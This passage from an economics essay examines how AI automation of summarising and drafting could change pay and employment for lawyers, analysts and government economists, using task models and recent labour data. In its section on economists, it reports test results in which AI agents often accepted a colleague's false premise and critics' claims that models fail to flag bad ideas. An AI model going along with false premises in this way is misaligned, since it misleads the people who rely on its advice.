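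If summarising and drafting are the expert part of a lawyer's job, and the loss of tasks does not outweigh the effect of easier entry, automating them should lower pay and increase the number of people doing legal work. In that case, the strong claim implies a greater threat to lawyers' incomes than to the number of jobs. If summarising and drafting only support the expert part, automating them should raise pay and reduce the number of lawyers. Licensing complicates the first case, because a paralegal who could now do a lawyer's work would still not be allowed to practise law.

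### When one weak task spoils the rest

The expertise model treats a task mainly as a barrier to entry. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb instead consider how doing one task well or badly affects the value of the others. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. A legal memo with an excellent account of the case law and a reckless recommendation is less than half as good as a memo that gets both right.

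In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time, h, among n tasks. The quality of a task is a × h_s, where h_s is the time spent on it and a is the worker's productivity, and output is the product of all the qualities. A worker who splits the time evenly produces

(a × h/n)^n.

If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker has all of h for the others, and output becomes

θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k).

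Suppose the lawyer's job consists of drafting and advising, and a and h are both 1. A lawyer who spends half the time on each does both at quality 0.5, so output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a model drafts at quality 0.9, the lawyer still does the advising and can spend all the time on it, so output rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is 3.6 times as high.

In this example, automation raises output even if the model drafts worse than the lawyer did, as long as θ is above 0.25, half the lawyer's own quality. The lawyer's extra time on advice makes up for the worse draft. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

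These gains are probably overestimates, because they depend on quality rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a recommendation rarely makes it twice as good. If quality instead rises with the square root of time, output before automation is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and automation raises output only 1.8 times. The drafts must also be better for automation to help at all, with a quality of at least 0.5, or 71% of the lawyer's.

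Higher output per lawyer usually raises pay, but the number of lawyers employed depends on demand. Imas explains this in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* using the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose each lawyer can do twice as much work and the price of legal advice halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, clients buy 1.41 times as much advice, and 71 lawyers can do what used to take 100. If it is 1.5, clients buy 2.83 times as much, and firms need 141 lawyers. There is no general reason to expect either result. Many small importers who now settle without advice might pay for a cheap memo, but lower fees would not lead many more people to divorce.

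Imas also argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks left. Suppose 100 workers cost a firm $10 million a year, and automating any one task costs $10 million. If the job has 20 equal tasks, automating one saves at most $500,000 a year in working time. If only one task is left, automating it saves the whole $10 million a year. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose job combines research, analysis, presentations and dealing with clients. A reader commented on the article that workers in complex jobs could become more and more valuable until the last task is automated, and then lose their jobs at once.

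Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the optimistic version of the argument in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans starts from this comment in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and asks when it holds. A lawyer freed from document review can put more care into strategy, but there may also be less legal work available. Every task in Gans's model is essential, so it hardly matters whether drafting is "core", only whether there is another task that the machine cannot do.

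### Whether an employer can separate the tasks

Both models assume that the worker who loses drafting keeps the rest of the job. An employer could instead buy drafting from a software company and hire somebody only to advise. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the effect of AI depends on the cost of taking a task out of a job. Employers hire for whole jobs, so a worker may keep a task that AI can do if splitting it off costs too much. A job is a weak bundle if the employer can separate its tasks cheaply, and a strong bundle if not.

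Suppose the housing analyst spends 40 hours on a policy, half of it summarising and drafting and the other half advising. If the analyst keeps both parts and uses a model as an assistant, the summarising and drafting take 10 hours and the whole job takes 30. If the ministry hands the summarising and drafting entirely to a model, the analyst needs only the 20 hours for advising, plus time to brief the model and absorb its output.

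| Extra hours if the ministry splits the job | Cheaper arrangement | Analysts needed for work that took 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weak bundle) | Split: 23 hours | 58 |
| 15 (strong bundle) | Keep together: 30 hours | 75 |

The last column assumes that demand for the work stays the same. The split is worthwhile if it adds fewer than ten hours. An analyst who has to read the responses anyway to answer the minister's questions gains little from somebody else's summary, but one who needs only the counts can get them from any competent supplier.

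Princeton's summary of a talk on this research gives three reasons why a job's tasks may stay bundled together. The tasks may need coordinating in time, doing one may teach the worker something useful for another, or the employer may be able to judge only the combined result. The talk's example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they do. Radiologists are now in short supply, although the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against patients' histories, decide what is urgent, discuss cases and sign reports. But the article attributes part of the shortage to an ageing population, so the example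 does not show that bundling alone protected radiologists' jobs.

Jobs at the other extreme consist mainly of one task that is easy to separate and check. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, names writing as a job where AI is already beginning to work without a person. Nurses and store managers, whose thinking work is tied to physical work and dealing with people, fall in between.

AI can also weaken the bundle. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, AI that only reduces the information lost when work passes between people can change how tasks are grouped into jobs, without automating any of them. For example, an agent that reads the client's whole file would cut the 15 extra hours in the table. The tasks could also be regrouped into broader jobs. *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a hospital where AI reads the scans, and the radiologist either supervises the AI as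 well as consulting with doctors, or leaves the supervision to a new specialist.

The models make the following predictions for an occupation in which AI takes over summarising and drafting.

| Model | If these tasks are the core | If they only support it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | More people can do the job, and pay falls | Fewer, more expert workers with higher pay |
| Complementary tasks | The job disappears only if no essential task is left | Remaining tasks improve, pay rises, and employment depends on demand |
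| Task bundles | If clients can buy them separately, little is left to pay for | A weak bundle shrinks to the remaining tasks, and a strong one stays whole and gets faster |

### What the employment figures show

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A November 2025 version found a 16% gap and no decline among older workers, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

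The evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (reported in Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). In the United States, Yale University's Budget Lab reported on 14 October that its measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment (reported in EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

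The Stanford and Yale results can both be right, because a large effect on a small group barely changes the total. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are a tenth of all workers and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in that group would amount to about 0.4% of all jobs (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.19), even if none of the people affected found other work. Ordinary economic fluctuations would easily hide it. Similarly, hiring in France could fall without visibly changing headcount, because the people hired in one year are only a small part of the workforce.

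Errors in measuring exposure could also hide an effect. Bick and colleagues think that estimating exposure from chat logs is probably inaccurate, and they list work by Brynjolfsson's team among the employment studies that do this. Suppose the true gap between exposed and unexposed workers is 20%, and researchers put a quarter of each group in the wrong one. The measured gap is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20, or 10%. Random errors like these would make Yale's finding of no effect less reassuring, and would mean the true gap is larger than the one measured in the Stanford data. Errors that follow a pattern could create a false gap. For example, if a method overstated the exposure of occupations that were shrinking for other reasons, researchers would wrongly attribute the decline to AI.

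None of these results suggests that models have taken over the core of professional work. That is weak evidence about what models can do, because people were using generative AI for only about 5% of work hours in August 2026. But it counts against the forecast that mass displacement would quickly follow once models became capable.

The decline among young workers also fits poorly with one of the expertise model's predictions. If AI had already removed the hardest tasks from professional jobs, beginners should be finding it easier to get in, but in the United States and France they seem to be finding it harder. The pattern fits better with AI removing the easier tasks and leaving work that requires experience, as critics of the strong claim would expect. Data on pay would help to test this. If AI has raised the requirements, the young people who still get these jobs should earn more than before,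 whereas if demand for young workers has simply fallen, their pay should have fallen too.

### Whether juniors lose out because they summarise and draft

O*NET has one entry for lawyers, so a first-year associate and a senior partner get the same exposure score. Yet the associate may spend most of the week summarising rulings and drafting memos, tasks that only support the partner's work of advising clients. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* reports a consistent result, in which the bundling of tasks protects the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

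This plausibly explains the Stanford gap, and Tawil makes a similar point about law. Top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so firms have a strong reason to use AI wherever they can, and they may hire fewer juniors each year while keeping their partners. It is also much easier not to hire people than to dismiss them, so any change in how firms work should affect new hires first.

But firms hire fewer newcomers in almost any slowdown, so a fall in youth hiring is not enough to show that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Those companies employ many people in occupations exposed to AI. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI is at least partly responsible there.

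Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and programmers have been quick to adopt it. If most of the missing young workers are programmers, the gap is evidence about writing code, where a program can check the result, but only weak evidence about summarising and drafting. Employers may also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do in a few years, in which case the gap reflects their forecasts rather than the models' current abilities.

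AI could instead increase demand for beginners. In the experiment with 758 consultants, the weaker half gained more from using GPT-4 on tasks that suited GPT-4. If AI makes beginners nearly as good as experienced staff, firms should want more of them, since they are cheaper. This holds only if someone has enough experience to catch the beginners' mistakes.

The claim that juniors are losing out because they do the summarising and drafting is reasonable but not yet proven. The best test would compare juniors whose occupations are equally exposed to AI but involve different work. If those who mainly write documents are losing ground and those who mainly deal with clients are not, the claim is probably right. *The Last Ten Per Cent* recommends collecting this kind of information, including how workers divide their time before and after a firm adopts AI and whether job advertisements describe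 new specialist roles.

### The case of economists

Economists have been arguing about their own jobs since October 2026, when Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, launched a website called Econvitals. It offers data, briefings and an analysis of whether each Federal Reserve official leans towards higher or lower interest rates. Furman built it in his spare time, mostly with Claude. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) estimates that such a site used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Offered a choice between 20 CEA staff and current AI systems, Furman told Irwin, "I would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems".

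Furman gave a more careful version in November. The Council of Economic Advisers had about 35 staff, including around ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and around ten juniors, many headed for a PhD. According to Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did from 2013 to early 2017. Those ten would go to meetings, talk to Congress and the press, and argue with other economists, while AI did most of the analysis and writing.

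Jason Furman argues that a job's exposure to AI depends on its mix of tasks rather than on the worker's talent. In the 1990s he was a junior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), where he wrote short memos, tracked data and worked on reports and speeches. He thinks AI under senior direction could easily do 95% of that job. The other 5% included finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then the chair, who had spilled something on his. When Furman himself was chair, he mostly briefed the president, testified and made speeches, which AI can't do. Junior staff at the White House's National Economic Council are probably safer than some senior economists at the CEA, because much of their work is running meetings and building coalitions.

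In the models' terms, Furman considers the junior economist's job a weak bundle, because the junior does the analysis on a computer and emails it to the person who uses it. He thinks a machine can therefore take the junior's place without disturbing the rest of the work. The critics dispute each part of this argument.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, thinks the writing depends on knowing its readers. He wrote that officials want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip, and that "the human skill of reading-the-room is paramount." *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects this and other replies. This is a good argument for keeping some staff, but it does not show that the council needs 35 people, because ten who attend the meetings could tell a model about the president's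 agenda and travel.

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the CEA, makes a stronger objection. She says that the council's most important job is stopping bad ideas, and that AI models often fail to point them out. 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, recounts her example of the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, when he was a CEA economist in the 1960s. Sahm adds that juniors are often the best at pointing out bad ideas because they have not yet absorbed every doctrine of the field.

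Some of the test results support Sahm. Agents in DAYJOB often accepted a false premise in a colleague's request, and the 15 models that answered economists' survey questions agreed with one another far more than economists do. But a model would probably have objected to the atomic bombs, since almost everything written on the subject is against them. It would have more trouble objecting to a bad idea that most economists like.

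In Sahm's other example, a magazine writer claimed to be among the nearly half of Americans who could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, and the president wanted to know why this was still true seven years into a recovery. The staff went through every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm thinks AI would have sped up the data work but not improved the answer, because nobody had an answer yet. Sahm later ran the Federal Reserve survey that contained the question, and traces the Sahm rule, which signals the start of recessions, to those years. If economists find their next question by doing the data work, the tasks are more tightly bundled than Furman thinks. But Sahm is an unusually successful economist, and most junior memos probably led to nothing similar.

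The critics' most direct evidence concerns demand. Casey Mulligan, now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools at two federal offices and found that they then needed more economists, because faster and better research attracted more requests. This is the high-elasticity case, while the CEA may be closer to the low-elasticity one because a president has limited time for briefings. Furman's estimate covers only what the council did in the past, as the essay says. The government could reasonably choose to keep all 35 people and give them AI, which might produce better advice.

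People also disagree about how well AI does the work. Furman told Irwin that AI with fact-checking agents is more reliable on facts than any human, though less creative than the best ones. EconoTimes reports that another of Furman's systems took about six hours to write a 65-page paper from a short prompt, and that Furman thought the paper was below the standard of a mid-level journal. In November, the best models still fell short on Epoch AI's research tasks. The two assessments are consistent if the CEA's routine work needs fewer new ideas than Epoch's research does.

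Reports of actual changes in economists' jobs are still anecdotal. *Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, gives the example of Jonathan Portes, a professor at King's College London, who once hired a part-time researcher for a study of how Britain's migration rules after Brexit affected the labour market. This year he updated the study in a few weeks with AI instead of hiring a junior researcher. The same article reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania think private-sector demand for new PhD economists could halve. Michael Saunders of Oxford Economics says that teams of economists had already shrunk a great deal in the decades before language models, so fewer posts in future would not by themselves prove that AI was the cause.

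The three models also leave out the training that is lost when AI replaces juniors. Sahm points out that Furman's former staff went on to run Treasury economic policy and a Federal Reserve institute and to found the Yale Budget Lab, and Furman acknowledges that people learn by doing the work AI can now do. An employer recovers part of the cost of training a junior economist through the memos the junior writes. If a model writes the memos, the employer pays for the training without getting that work, and another employer may then hire the economist. Each office could therefore have good reason to hire fewer juniors, even if the profession as a whole ends up short of experienced people.
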